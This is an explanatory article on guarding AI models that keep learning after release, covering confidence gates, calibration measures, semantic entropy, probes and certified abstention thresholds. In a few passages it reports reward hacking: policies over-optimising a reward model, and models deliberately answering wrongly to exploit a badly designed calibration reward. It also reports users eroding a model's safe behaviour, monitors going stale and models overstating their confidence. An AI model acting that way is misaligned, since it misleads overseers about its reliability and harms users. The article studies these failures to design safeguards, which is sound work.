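# Safety guards for AI models that learn while in use: withholding uncertain outputs and recalibrating reward models

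## How a deployed model can keep learning, and where guards are placed

A language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word fragment. Its behaviour depends on its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. Most developers fix the weights before release, so nothing a user types afterwards changes them. Some developers also collect users' reactions and use them for further training, so users may get a slightly different model the next month, or even later the same day. They do this because a model with fixed weights repeats a mistake however often users correct it, and has no information about events after its training. But a model that learns from its users can also learn the wrong things from them.

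Developers can guard this process in two ways. They can add a gate, a rule that withholds or flags an answer when the system's confidence in it is low. They can also repeatedly correct, or recalibrate, the reward model, a second model that scores answers during training.

### How a model learns from feedback

The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback, which Liu, Shi and Sun (2026) describe in three stages in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*. First, people write good answers to sample questions, and the model learns to imitate them. Next, people compare pairs of answers to the same question and pick the better one. Developers use these choices to train the reward model, which takes a question and an answer and returns a single number. Finally, the policy, which is the model whose outputs users see, writes its own answers. The reward model scores them, and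 training adjusts the policy's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes the same process for ChatGPT, except that the company combines several reward signals, including ones for correctness, safety and whether users like the answer.

The reward model usually rests on a simple formula. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model predicts that a person will prefer A with probability

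1 / (1 + e^−(r(A) − r(B))).

Equal scores give a prediction of 50%, a lead of one point gives about 73%, and a lead of two points gives about 88%. The predictions depend only on the difference between scores, so adding ten to every score would not change them. A score of four therefore does not measure how likely an answer is to be correct, and a gate needs some other number.

The reward model only approximates what people want, so a policy trained against it for long enough may learn to produce answers that score well but aren't good. The usual precaution is to penalise the policy for drifting from a reference model, typically the policy as it stood after the first stage. Training then maximises the average reward minus τ times the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two models, which measures how differently they spread their probabilities over possible answers. A larger τ keeps the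 policy closer to the reference model but limits how far training can increase the reward.

### One request through the loop

Suppose a customer asks an online shop's support assistant whether she can return headphones she has already opened. The policy model drafts an answer saying she can return them within thirty days. Before she sees it, the system computes a confidence score, say 0.82, which estimates the chance that the answer is right. The gate compares this score with a threshold, say 0.75, and shows her the answer because the score is higher. If the score had been 0.60, the gate would have held the answer back and sent the question to a human employee, or shown the answer with a warning.

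This comparison is only as reliable as the score's calibration, which is how closely stated probabilities match observed frequencies. About 80% of the answers that score about 0.8 should be right. If only 60% are, the system is overconfident, and a threshold of 0.75 lets through many more errors than the shop expected.

Code editors have used gates like this for some years. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain write in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* that the editor Cursor shows a predicted edit only when the model's confidence in it is high enough. They also report that in 2022 the programmer Parth Thakkar found a filter in GitHub Copilot that skipped any suggestion scoring below 15%. Their best guess is that the score estimated the chance that the user would accept the suggestion, which is not quite the same as the chance that it was correct.

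The shop's customer then reacts to the answer. She may give explicit feedback by pressing a thumbs-down button, or implicit signals by writing that the website gives a different rule, asking for a human, or closing the window. Some implicit signals are hard to read, since a customer who leaves may have got what she needed or may have given up. The system logs the reaction with the question and the answer. Later the developers either use the log to retrain the reward model or turn the reactions into rewards directly, and then train the policy on the result. They save the new weights as a checkpoint, a version that they can deploy or restore. In a release check, they run the checkpoint on a set of test questions and deploy it if it does no worse than the version in service. The next customer reacts to the new version's answers, and the cycle repeats.

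The gate sits between the policy and the customer, so it can block a wrong answer about headphones today, but it doesn't stop the policy from learning bad behavior from yesterday's log. Recalibration addresses that problem between the log and the next round of training, too late to help the customer who is waiting now. The release check catches some of what recalibration missed, if the tests cover it.

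### Threshold, reward model and weights change at different speeds

The threshold is one number. The shop can move it in minutes, and the new value applies from the next question onwards.

The reward model takes longer to update because someone has to supply fresh judgements. *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback* (2026) starts with a proxy reward model trained on an "expert" model's grades of the starting policy's answers. At a fixed interval, such as every few hundred training steps, the researchers collect the expert's grades for new answers from the latest checkpoint, fine-tune the proxy on those grades, and then continue training the policy. The exact interval made little difference, within reason.

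They collect new answers each time because of distribution shift, a difference between the data a system was trained on and the data it now receives. A reward model trained on last month's answers may misjudge this month's if the policy now produces longer or more confident ones. The remedy is on-policy data, which is data generated by the version of the model now in training. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain also need on-policy data, but for a different reason. Their training method uses the suggestions users accept and reject to estimate which way to move the weights, and the estimate is valid only for the version that made those suggestions. After each update they therefore have to deploy the new version to users and collect new responses, which takes 1.5 to 2 hours.

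The policy's weights usually change most slowly, because each new version must be trained, tested and rolled out. OpenAI released five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of its GPT-4o model in the year after May 2024. Cursor is at the fast end and can ship a new version of its coding model, Composer, every five hours.

The mismatch in speeds can cause trouble by itself. The shop might have chosen its threshold of 0.75 when answers with that score were right three times in four. If a new checkpoint's confidence scores run a tenth higher across the board but its answers are no more accurate, the gate will show answers that it would have withheld the week before, even though its threshold hasn't changed.

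### Continuous updates, batch updates and memory

In continuous, or online, updating, the model's weights change in response to users' reactions while it is serving them. In batch updating, the developer logs the reactions, trains a new version on them, and replaces the old version. An early documented case of continuous updating is Monolith, a recommendation system from ByteDance, the company behind TikTok. The 2022 Interconnects newsletter essay *RLHF, 'online' ML systems, and RL going mainstream* quotes ByteDance's description of a training process that reads user actions in real time, adjusts its own copy of the parameters, and periodically copies them to the live system, where they take effect at once. According to the essay, most services at that time used such data only in batches.

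Much of the work described as "online" learning for language models runs in batches. In *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models* (2026), the researchers deploy a model, record its interactions, extract lessons from the records, train those lessons into the weights on a server and deploy the updated model. *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (2026) reports an "online evolution" experiment with two batches. The first used existing logs, and the second used reactions to the newly trained model's answers. Every method compared improved in both rounds, though a program simulated the users. Composer also learns in batches, but very short ones. *Improving Composer through real-time RL*, by Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, describes collecting billions of tokens (word fragments) from interactions with one checkpoint, computing an update, running tests and only then deploying.

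The difference matters for safety because after each batch, however short, the developer can test the new version and refuse to release it. Strictly continuous updating doesn't allow this unless the developer builds in a point for testing.

A system can also adapt without any change to its weights. In *Continual Learning Requires Evaluating Trajectories*, Pacchiardi, Paskov and colleagues distinguish adaptation within one conversation, through a store that persists between conversations, and through changes to the system's own weights. With a persistent store, the support assistant might look up a note that this customer bought her headphones in March and use it in its answer. Developers can also change the model's behaviour for all users without training by rewriting the system prompt, the standing instructions that the model receives before each conversation.

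Changes to a document store are much easier to undo than changes to a model's weights. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* (2026) points out that an operator can delete a harmful document from a store, but nobody knows how to reliably remove a harmful pattern from weights. Restoring an older checkpoint removes the pattern, along with everything else the model has learned since then.

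### What companies do, and what they disclose

Memory features are widely used, but Pacchiardi and colleagues say that updating a model's weights from experience after deployment is still being researched. They do not count new versions from the developer as continual learning, so developers could still be doing a great deal of batch training on user data. Other accounts from early 2026 agree. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative wrote in January that continual learning at scale had not reached the most capable ("frontier") models, which their developers update in discrete phases. Lawfare, a publication on law and security, reported that researchers had not yet made the technique robust enough for large language models. Composer is the clearest disclosed case of near-continuous updating. xAI's Grok 4.20 may be another, if AIGazine is right that it learns from user feedback on a weekly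 cycle.

Batch training on user data is common. King, Klyman and colleagues (2025), in *User Privacy and Large Language Models*, read the privacy policies of Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI as they stood in May 2025, and found that all six companies appeared to train on users' chats by default. GitHub changed its terms in April 2026 to cover prompts, suggestions and code snippets from individual Copilot accounts, with an opt-out, as GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) sets out. Pressing a thumbs button can override a user's general choice: under OpenAI's *How your data is used to improve model performance*, a rating may bring the entire conversation into training even after the user has opted out. Anthropic asks for permission to train on ordinary consumer chats, but it stores a rated conversation for up to five years and may train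 on it, according to Anthropic's *Is my data used for model training?*

However, OpenAI does not by default train on data from its API, the interface other companies use to build products on its models. If the shop built its assistant that way, OpenAI would not train on its customers' complaints unless the shop chose to share them. For the assistant to learn from those complaints, the shop would need to keep its own logs and arrange its own training.

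Most companies disclose little about how they train on user data. OpenAI and Anthropic state on their help pages that user data may enter training, but don't explain there when this happens or whether a thumbs-down goes to a reward model, the policy or both. OpenAI disclosed that an April 2025 update to GPT-4o had used thumbs ratings as an extra reward signal, but only when it withdrew the update. *The 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), which scores developers on their openness, recorded a fall in the average score from 58 out of 100 to 40 in a year, and listed the use of models after deployment among the most opaque subjects. Part of that fall may come from new indicators and newly added companies. Partnership on AI, which tracks how far developers follow recommended practices, rated progress on sharing user feedback as only moderate for 2025–2026, even among the leaders.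 Public sources therefore show that many companies train on user data, but not how often most of them do so or how much weight they give it.

### Why a frozen model needs less guarding

When testers examine a frozen model, they examine the same model that users will get. Their results can still mislead, because tests never cover every question and the world changes. For example, the shop may start selling a product that no test mentioned. Once a model learns in use, its own changes become a second source of distribution shift, and a test report describes an earlier version. Repeating the tests before each release partly addresses this, but it gets harder as releases speed up, because some checks need people and time. OpenAI's internal experts spend what the company calls "significant time" with each new model before launch, which is hard to fit into a five-hour cycle.

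Users also help to write the training data. *Teaching AI to learn*, a piece of journalism from Transformer, gives this as a reason to be glad that today's weights stay fixed during a chat. If every reaction changed them, malicious users could easily teach a model to be racist, and well-meaning users would probably make it forget its original training over time. The Oxford authors imagine a case that involves no attack. Users push back when a coding assistant refuses a request, many of them for legitimate reasons, and a model that learns from user satisfaction gradually refuses less. Safe behaviour has no separate, protected set of weights, so an update that makes the model more agreeable can also make it less likely to refuse. This thought experiment doesn't show how fast the change would happen, but it requires no unusual circumstances.

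The guards can go out of date in the same way. Pacchiardi and colleagues note that developers calibrate monitors on the released checkpoint, and that these monitors may later raise alarms over inputs the system has learned to handle, or miss kinds of failure that did not exist when the developers set them up. A gate has the same weakness because it relies on a confidence score checked against one version of the model.

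## Measuring how uncertain an output is

A gate needs a number that tends to be lower for wrong answers than for right ones. Developers can compute one from the probabilities the model gave to the words in its answer, how well repeated answers agree, the model's own assessment of its answer, or activity inside the network. All of these methods rely on the model that wrote the answer, and none checks the answer against an outside source, such as the shop's returns policy, when the request comes in. This makes some errors hard to catch.

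### Calibration and ranking

Besides being calibrated, a score can rank well, meaning it is usually higher for right answers than for wrong ones. It can have either property without the other. Suppose the shop's assistant answers 70% of questions correctly and gives every answer a score of 0.7. That score is perfectly calibrated, but a gate can't use it to choose which answers to withhold. A score that was 0.4 for every right answer and 0.3 for every wrong one would be poorly calibrated, but a gate could use it to separate them perfectly.

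The usual measure of calibration is expected calibration error (ECE). Testers sort answers into bands by confidence and find the gap in each band between the average confidence and the share of right answers. They then average the gaps, giving more weight to bands with more answers:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) × |c_b − a_b|

Here n_b is the number of answers in band b, N is the total number of answers, c_b is the average confidence in the band and a_b is the share of its answers that were right. A score of zero is perfect. The score depends partly on how many bands the testers choose (ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues, 2026, *ConfidenceBench*).

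The usual measure of ranking is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one, with ties counting as half. Chance gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. Below 0.5, wrong answers tend to score higher than right ones.

A model's stated confidence far exceeded its success rate in an experiment by Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues (2026), reported in *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* They told OpenAI's ChatGPT 5.6 Sol Ultra to choose 100 unsolved problems in geometric analysis, a branch of mathematics, that it believed it had at least an even chance of settling, and to state the probability for each. They excluded 13 problems that had already been solved or had faulty wording. The model solved nine of the remaining 87.

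| Stated probability | Problems | Average stated | Share solved |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50–0.59 | 42 | 0.525 | 0.048 |
| 0.60–0.69 | 19 | 0.621 | 0.053 |
| 0.70–0.79 | 17 | 0.724 | 0.176 |
| 0.80–0.89 | 8 | 0.825 | 0.375 |
| 0.90–0.99 | 1 | 0.900 | 0.000 |

The ECE, the weighted average of the gaps, was 0.513, which is very poor. But the AUROC was 0.714, though this is a rough estimate because there were only nine successes. Four of them were among the 17 problems with a stated chance of at least 75%. A mathematician could reasonably use the stated chances to decide which problem to try first, but not to predict how many the model would solve.

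Calibration matters when a team treats its threshold as a probability, but ranking matters most when the team chooses the threshold by testing different values on answers people have already graded.

### Token likelihood

The score that takes the least computation uses probabilities the model has already calculated. Before writing each token, the model assigns a probability to every possible next token. Multiplying the probabilities of the tokens it actually wrote gives the probability of the whole answer. Three tokens with probabilities of 0.9, 0.8 and 0.9 give about 0.65. Long answers get low scores simply because they have more tokens, so developers often average the logarithms of the token probabilities instead.

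Averaging token probabilities can hide a model's uncertainty about an important word. Suppose an answer has ten tokens, and the model gives nine of them a probability of 0.99 but gives "thirty", the number of days, only 0.4. The geometric mean is about 0.90 per token, which looks safe. Using the lowest probability in the answer avoids this problem. In a test on mathematics problems, Yang, Shirkavand and colleagues (2026), in *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models*, found that this minimum did almost as well as comparing five separate answers. It scored 0.76 against 0.78 on macro F1, a measure from 0 to 1 that gives equal weight to identifying problems the model can solve and those it can't.

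More fundamentally, token likelihood measures the probability of a particular wording. *Detecting hallucinations in large language models using semantic entropy* (Farquhar, Kossen and colleagues, 2024) gives "Paris", "It's Paris" and "France's capital Paris" as three wordings of the same answer. A model that is certain of the answer may still divide its probability among them, so each looks doubtful. Companies that sell access to a model also often withhold its token probabilities, which makes token likelihood hard to use in practice.

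### Agreement and semantic entropy

Another approach is to ask the model the same question several times, sampling tokens with some randomness, and check whether the answers match. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate* describes a chatbot that gave three different titles for one researcher's dissertation, all of them wrong. Each title might have looked plausible alone, but the disagreement showed that the model was guessing.

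Comparing even two answers to the same question can help identify uncertain outputs. Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, had four leading models answer 4,326 factual questions twice and judge whether their two answers were consistent. If they were, the model gave the first answer, and otherwise it abstained. For GPT-5, the published scores imply that wrong answers fell from 44% of questions to 14%, while right answers fell from 49% to 42%. Many users would accept that trade, though it lowers the model's score on a test that counts only right answers.

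Matching is easy for dates and harder for sentences. Farquhar and colleagues address this with semantic entropy, which measures how widely the answers spread over different meanings. The method has three steps:

1. Sample several answers to the same question.
2. Group them by meaning. Two answers belong together if each one implies the other, which a second language model can judge. *Semantic Entropy Probes* (2024) describes the procedure: compare each answer with the groups so far, add it to one that matches, and start a new group if none does.
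3. Compute the entropy of the groups. In the simplest version, which *HalluScan* (2026) sets out, p_k is the share of the samples in group k, and the entropy is H = −Σ p_k ln p_k.

Suppose the shop samples ten answers to the question about opened headphones. Seven give her thirty days to return them, two give her fourteen, and one says that she can't return them at all. The groups have shares of 0.7, 0.2 and 0.1, so

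H = −(0.7 ln 0.7 + 0.2 ln 0.2 + 0.1 ln 0.1) ≈ 0.25 + 0.32 + 0.23 = 0.80 nats.

A nat is the unit of entropy computed with natural logarithms. Ten answers with ten different meanings would give the maximum entropy, ln 10 or about 2.30 nats, and this question's entropy is about a third of that.

The 0.80 applies to the question as a whole rather than to any one answer, so it stays the same whether the shop shows the customer one of the seven majority answers or the odd one out, and whether the majority is right or wrong. Suppose the shop cut its return period to fourteen days last week, and the model learned only the old rule. All ten answers may then give thirty days. They would form one group with a share of 1, and since ln 1 = 0, the entropy would be zero, just as it would be for ten identical right answers. Sampling a hundred answers instead of ten wouldn't help, because an error that the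 model makes every time causes no disagreement between answers.

Farquhar and colleagues designed semantic entropy to catch what they call confabulations, errors that change arbitrarily from one sample to the next, and not mistakes that a model has learned from bad data. Across 30 combinations of model and task, semantic entropy had an average AUROC of 0.790, against 0.691 for an entropy that ignores meaning. This result suggests that a large share of the models' errors were arbitrary, though the main tests used models from the Llama 2, Falcon and Mistral families, which are now old.

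The grouping step can also separate answers that don't conflict. In one of the paper's examples, some answers dated the launch of a television service to 1998 and others to 1 October 1998. The method put them in different groups and reported uncertainty. Long answers are harder to handle because they contain many claims. For biographies, the researchers split each one into separate claims, wrote questions that each claim would answer, and computed the entropy of new answers to those questions.

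Generating ten samples takes roughly ten times as much computation as generating one, and sorting them may require comparing up to 45 pairs. A Bayesian estimator in *Hallucination Detection on a Budget* (2025) reaches the same performance with 41% fewer samples on average. It still needs several samples for every question, which could be too slow for a live chat.

### Asking the model about its own answer

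A developer can ask the model to state its confidence as a number from 0 to 100. This adds only a few tokens and works even when the provider hides the token probabilities.

Models vary widely in how good their stated probabilities are. ffrench-Constant and colleagues put 200 multiple-choice questions to 15 models, three times each, and measured the results with the Brier score. This is the average squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one, so lower is better. Picking at random among four options and stating 25% each time would score 0.1875, and five of the models did worse. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview did best, both with 0.103, while Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite scored 0.367. They stress that the most accurate model was not the best calibrated, but the two models being compared are the top two, and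 their scores match to three decimal places. The Brier score also rewards accuracy, so it isn't a pure test of calibration.

Small models are often worse at stating their confidence accurately. *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence* (2026) reports that models with 3 to 9 billion parameters state close to maximum confidence more than 90% of the time, whether or not they are right. A threshold on stated confidence can therefore do little to separate their right answers from their wrong ones. The paper finds that the models' token probabilities separate them considerably better.

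A developer can also have the model check its own answer. After the model answers the question, the developer shows it that answer in a second prompt and asks whether it is correct. The score is the probability that the model assigns to "True" as the next token. This requires one more pass through the model.

Phalod (2026), in *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?*, tested whether the extra pass is worth it. The study compared self-checking with averaged and summed token likelihood in five open models with 1 to 8 billion parameters, using two sets of multiple-choice questions. One set, ARC-Challenge, requires reasoning and knowledge. On that set, self-checking with the strongest model, Qwen-7B, raised AUROC to 0.886, from 0.555 with averaged likelihood. A gate that allowed errors in 10% of the answers it showed could have shown 46% of all answers, up from about 1%.

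But summed likelihood needs no extra pass, and it would have allowed the same gate to show 33% of outputs. When Phalod averaged error rates over all levels of coverage, summed likelihood had a lower rate than self-checking for two other models, Phi-2 and Qwen-1.5B.

TruthfulQA, which tests for common misconceptions, was harder. With Qwen-7B, self-checking reached an AUROC of 0.667 and summed likelihood reached 0.742, though the comparison is not exact because summed likelihood sometimes picks a different answer. With TinyLlama, the smallest model, AUROC fell from 0.562 with averaged likelihood to 0.363 with self-checking, so wrong answers usually scored higher than right ones. Rewording the checking prompt raised Qwen-1.5B's AUROC from 0.548 to 0.620. Phalod suggests that a model may notice a mistake in its reasoning but accept a false statement that reads fluently. That would explain the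 pattern, but the two test sets also differ in other ways.

### Probes that read internal activations

A probe is a small classifier that reads a model's activations, the numbers the network computes as it processes text. To build one, developers run the model on questions with known answers, record its activations and mark each of its answers right or wrong. They then train the probe to predict from the activations whether an answer is right. A trained probe takes almost no extra compute to run, and it can estimate whether the model will answer correctly before the model starts writing.

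Building the probe requires marked answers and access to the model's internals, and the probe may work badly on unfamiliar questions. A similar classifier in Farquhar and colleagues' tests averaged an AUROC of 0.687, and did worse when trained on one set of questions and tested on another. If the model keeps learning, each update may also change what its activations mean, so the developer would need to test the probe again on every new checkpoint and perhaps refit it.

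A probe might catch the consistent errors that sampling misses. Phillips, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs*, tested this with four small models. They used 1,000 questions each from TriviaQA (general knowledge), BioASQ (biomedical research) and MedicalQA (medical exam questions with the answer options removed). Each model gave one main answer to each question, which another model marked, and ten other, varied answers, which the researchers used to compute the semantic entropy.

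Qwen answered many TriviaQA questions with an entropy of almost exactly zero, some correctly and some incorrectly. The researchers call these errors "confidently wrong". The probe gave the same questions a range of scores, often rating the errors as riskier. The two signals were only moderately correlated, so the researchers combined the entropy and the probe's estimated chance of error in a logistic regression.

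The table gives the AUROC of semantic entropy, the probe and the combined score, in that order.

| Model | TriviaQA | BioASQ | MedicalQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.884 / 0.813 / 0.863 | 0.737 / 0.669 / 0.702 | 0.688 / 0.642 / 0.666 |
| Qwen3 4B | 0.844 / 0.888 / 0.910 | 0.717 / 0.709 / 0.722 | 0.648 / 0.671 / 0.681 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.752 / 0.752 / 0.785 | 0.777 / 0.746 / 0.761 | 0.701 / 0.755 / 0.789 |
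| Ministral 8B | 0.823 / 0.750 / 0.796 | 0.811 / 0.759 / 0.791 | 0.772 / 0.569 / 0.628 |

Phillips and colleagues conclude that adding the probe to entropy-based scores generally improves on those scores alone. The results support this for the scores that take less compute. Adding the probe to averaged token likelihood raised AUROC in 10 of the 12 pairings of model and question set. The evidence is much weaker for semantic entropy, where the combined score ranked answers better in only five of the 12 pairings and had a lower average over the four models on both BioASQ and MedicalQA. It did better on all three question sets for Qwen and worse on all three for Llama. Each test used only about 150 questions, so many of these differences could be noise.

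The researchers also set target error rates between 5% and 30% and measured how far the error rate among the answers shown was from each target. For Ministral on BioASQ, adding the probe to token likelihood cut the average gap from 18.7 percentage points to 7.0, and adding it to semantic entropy cut the gap from 7.1 to 6.1. But for Qwen on BioASQ, adding the probe to semantic entropy raised the gap from 19.7 points to 38.9. A probe can catch some confidently wrong answers, but a developer would have to test the combination on the model in question. Combining the probe with semantic entropy also still requires the ten samples.

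### How training changes confidence

A model's confidence depends partly on how its developers train and grade it. Kalai and colleagues argue that the first stage of training, predicting the next word in a large body of text, tends to produce calibrated probabilities. Most later grading rewards guessing. If a right answer earns one point and everything else earns nothing, a guess with a 10% chance of being right earns 0.1 points on average, while "I don't know" earns zero. Vempala, a co-author, goes further in the 2025 talk *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, arguing that such grading destroys calibration.

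Suppose instead that a wrong answer loses L points. Guessing then raises the expected score only if the chance of being right is above L / (1 + L), which is 75% for a penalty of three points and 90% for a penalty of nine. Kalai and colleagues stated these rules in the prompt and tested Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. The models abstained more as the penalty rose, but not nearly enough. All four scored below zero at both penalties, so they would have scored higher by never answering.

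Reinforcement learning on correctness can have a similar effect. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence*, Ma, Wen and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen3-8B with rewards for right answers to mathematics problems. Its average confidence rose from about 0.88 to above 0.98, and its overconfidence grew even as its accuracy improved. This happens because a policy can earn the maximum reward by putting all its probability on a single correct answer, and gains nothing by leaving some for other answers. It may then be just as confident in that answer on a slightly different question, where the answer is wrong. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) likewise warns that this training can concentrate probability on single outputs. Such training would probably also weaken semantic entropy as a measure of uncertainty, because a model with nearly all its probability on one answer will repeat it in almost every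 sample.

The obvious remedy is to reward honest confidence too, but a badly designed reward can teach a model to answer wrongly on purpose. *On the effectiveness of reward functions in reinforcement learning for confidence calibration* (Tan, Lin and colleagues, 2026) shows how this happens. Suppose the reward is the negative Brier score. A model that has a 70% chance of being right and honestly states 0.7 earns −0.21 on average. It does better by giving an answer it knows to be wrong and stating a confidence near zero, which earns almost 0. Adding one point for a right answer fixes this, since the honest answer then earns 0.49 on average. But if the designers give the Brier term more weight than correctness, deliberately wrong answers again earn more on hard questions. Tan and colleagues found models exploiting such flaws in the reward on practical datasets.

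Even a sound reward can be hard to train on. Ma and colleagues found that two existing methods for rewarding accuracy and calibration together improved calibration but reduced accuracy, because in an overconfident model the two goals push the weights in conflicting directions. Rewarding the reasoning and the stated confidence separately worked better. It cut expected calibration error (ECE) from 0.435 in the original model to 0.128, with accuracy about as high as in training that rewarded only correctness.

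Reinforcement learning can improve a model's self-knowledge when developers reward it directly. Yang and colleagues trained models to decide, before attempting a problem, whether to solve it or pass it to a stronger model. The reward was +1 when the decision matched the model's record over five earlier attempts and −1 when it didn't. On mathematics problems, Qwen3-4B reached a macro F1 of 0.80, slightly above 0.78 for agreement among five answers and 0.75 for semantic entropy, and it kept its ability to solve problems. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same labels, without any written reasoning, cut the models' mathematical performance to about a third of its original level on average. Because training can change a model's abilities this much, the researchers compared each trained model's decisions with new attempts by that model, not with the original record.

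## Setting the threshold and deciding what happens to withheld answers

Once the system has a confidence score, the developer must decide how high it has to be before the gate shows an answer. The oldest rule weighs the gain from a right answer against the loss from a wrong one, and Kalai and colleagues' penalties for wrong answers follow it. If a right answer earns 1 point, a wrong one loses c points and withholding the answer scores 0, then showing an answer with probability p of being right earns p − c(1 − p) on average. Showing it is therefore better than withholding it when p is greater than c / (1 + c), which is 75% if a wrong answer costs the shop three times what a right one is worth.

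The rule goes back to Chow (1970), *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, which gave the best rejection rule for pattern-recognition systems. *Optimal Strategies for Reject Option Classifiers* describes Chow's version as abstaining when the expected loss from a prediction is higher than the fixed loss from making none. The two versions are equivalent: silence scores 1 point less than a right answer and a wrong answer scores 1 + c less, so silence is better when (1 − p)(1 + c) > 1, which rearranges to the threshold above. Either version works only if p is calibrated.

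Stating the threshold in the prompt is not a reliable substitute for a gate outside the model. Kalai and colleagues found that leading models given a threshold this way abstained too little, and smaller models seem hardly to use the number at all. Moon (2026), in *Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance*, tested 12 versions of open models with 3 to 8 billion parameters. At a stated threshold of 75%, adding a line that told the model to reply only with its answer or "I abstain" raised the average abstention rate from 20% to 91%. But with that line in place, raising the threshold from 50% to 90% lowered the abstention rate by less than one percentage point, when it should have raised it, so the models were reacting to the wording rather than the number. *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?* (2026) also reports that models kept answering when the penalty for an error far outweighed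 the reward. A threshold applied outside the model does take effect as set. When Moon applied one to recalibrated self-checking scores, coverage fell from 46% to 17% to 4% as the threshold rose from 50% to 75% to 90%.

### Coverage and selective risk

Coverage is the share of requests for which the system shows an answer, and selective risk is the error rate among the answers shown. If the system drafts 1,000 answers, shows 800 and gets 40 of those wrong, its coverage is 80% and its selective risk is 5%. Raising the threshold lowers coverage and usually lowers selective risk, because it removes the least certain answers. How much the risk falls for each withheld answer depends on how well the score ranks correct answers above wrong ones.

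Judging a system requires both the share of questions it answers and its accuracy on those questions. *Strong Yet Controllable LLM Abstention Without Learning to Abstain* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares a model that answers 5% of questions with 99% accuracy to one that answers 80% with 90% accuracy. Out of all questions, the first answers about 5% correctly and 0.05% wrongly, while the second answers 72% correctly and 8% wrongly. These figures don't show which model is better at choosing what to withhold, because the second might also reach 99% accuracy if it answered only the 5% of questions it was most confident about.

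Many teams can't quantify the harm of a wrong answer, so they set a limit on selective risk instead, such as 10%. Because this limit applies to an average, reliable answers can offset doubtful ones that the cost rule would withhold. If 400 answers are each 98% likely to be right and another 100 are each only 60% likely to be right, the expected total is 48 errors in 500, or 9.6%, which is within the limit. With c = 3, the cost rule would withhold the 100 doubtful answers.

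### Certifying an error limit

The shop could grade some old answers, find the threshold at which 10% of those shown were wrong, and use it. But the graded answers are only a sample, and the true error rate at that threshold may be higher. Dong and Shinnou (2026), in *Uncertainty-Aware Abstention in Large Language Models with Provable Alignment Guarantees*, propose a method called CIC that allows for this. It works with any uncertainty score and has four steps:

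1. Collect a calibration set of questions with known answers. Run the model on them, and record each answer's score and whether it was wrong.
2. Fix a list of candidate thresholds before looking at the results.
3. For each candidate, count the answers it would show and the errors among them. Compute an upper confidence bound, a figure that the true error rate is very unlikely to exceed.
4. Choose the loosest threshold whose bound is within the limit. If none passes, report that the limit is unattainable.

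Suppose the shop tries 20 thresholds, sets a 10% limit on the error rate and accepts a 5% chance of wrongly certifying at least one threshold. Any of the 20 could pass because of a lucky sample, so CIC divides the 5% equally among them, allowing each 0.25%. One threshold lets through 500 of the calibration answers, and 15 of them are wrong, an observed error rate of 3%.

The simpler bound comes from Hoeffding's inequality. If e is the observed error rate, n the number of answers shown and γ the chance of failure allowed for this candidate, the bound is

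e + √(ln(1/γ) / 2n) = 0.03 + √(ln 400 / 1,000) ≈ 0.107.

The candidate fails under Hoeffding's inequality, which gives an upper bound of 10.7%. The Clopper–Pearson bound, which uses the exact binomial distribution, is just under 6%, so the same candidate passes. If the true error rate were at that bound, a sample of 500 would contain 15 or fewer errors only 0.25% of the time. Hoeffding's bound is higher because it allows for the most variable case, a true error rate near 50%, and error counts vary much less when errors are rare.

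Dong and Shinnou tested CIC on seven models with 3 to 14 billion parameters, using semantic entropy from ten samples as the score. They split each question set in half at random 100 times, calibrating on one half and testing on the other. The table shows averages for five of the models on TriviaQA, with a 10% limit and the Clopper–Pearson bound.

| Model | Error rate with no gate | Selective risk | Coverage |
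|---|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 16.9% | 8.6% | 56.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 16.3% | 8.6% | 51.7% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 12.5% | 9.1% | 83.3% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 11.5% | 9.0% | 93.7% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 8.8% | 8.8% | 99.9% |

Average risk stayed under the limit, but the weaker models had lower coverage. With the looser Hoeffding bound, Qwen2.5 3B's coverage fell to 38%. Stricter limits often could not be met. At a 5% limit, the Hoeffding version found no threshold in any of the 100 splits for six of the seven models, while the Clopper–Pearson version found one in every split for four of them. On CommonsenseQA, where Vicuna 13B was wrong 35% of the time, it answered 13% of questions under a 10% limit.

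These experiments do not quite follow the theorem. Dong and Shinnou tried every observed score as a threshold and gave each one the full failure allowance instead of dividing the allowance among them. They justify this as fixed-sequence testing, but that method requires the search to stop at the first threshold that fails, and their published pseudocode continues past it. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) includes a similar search over 100 thresholds, also without dividing the allowance. With one model, the search broke a 10% limit in 11% of trials, although the method was supposed to allow this in only 5%. Some of that excess may be noise in the test sets, but a developer who wants the guarantee should still divide the allowance.

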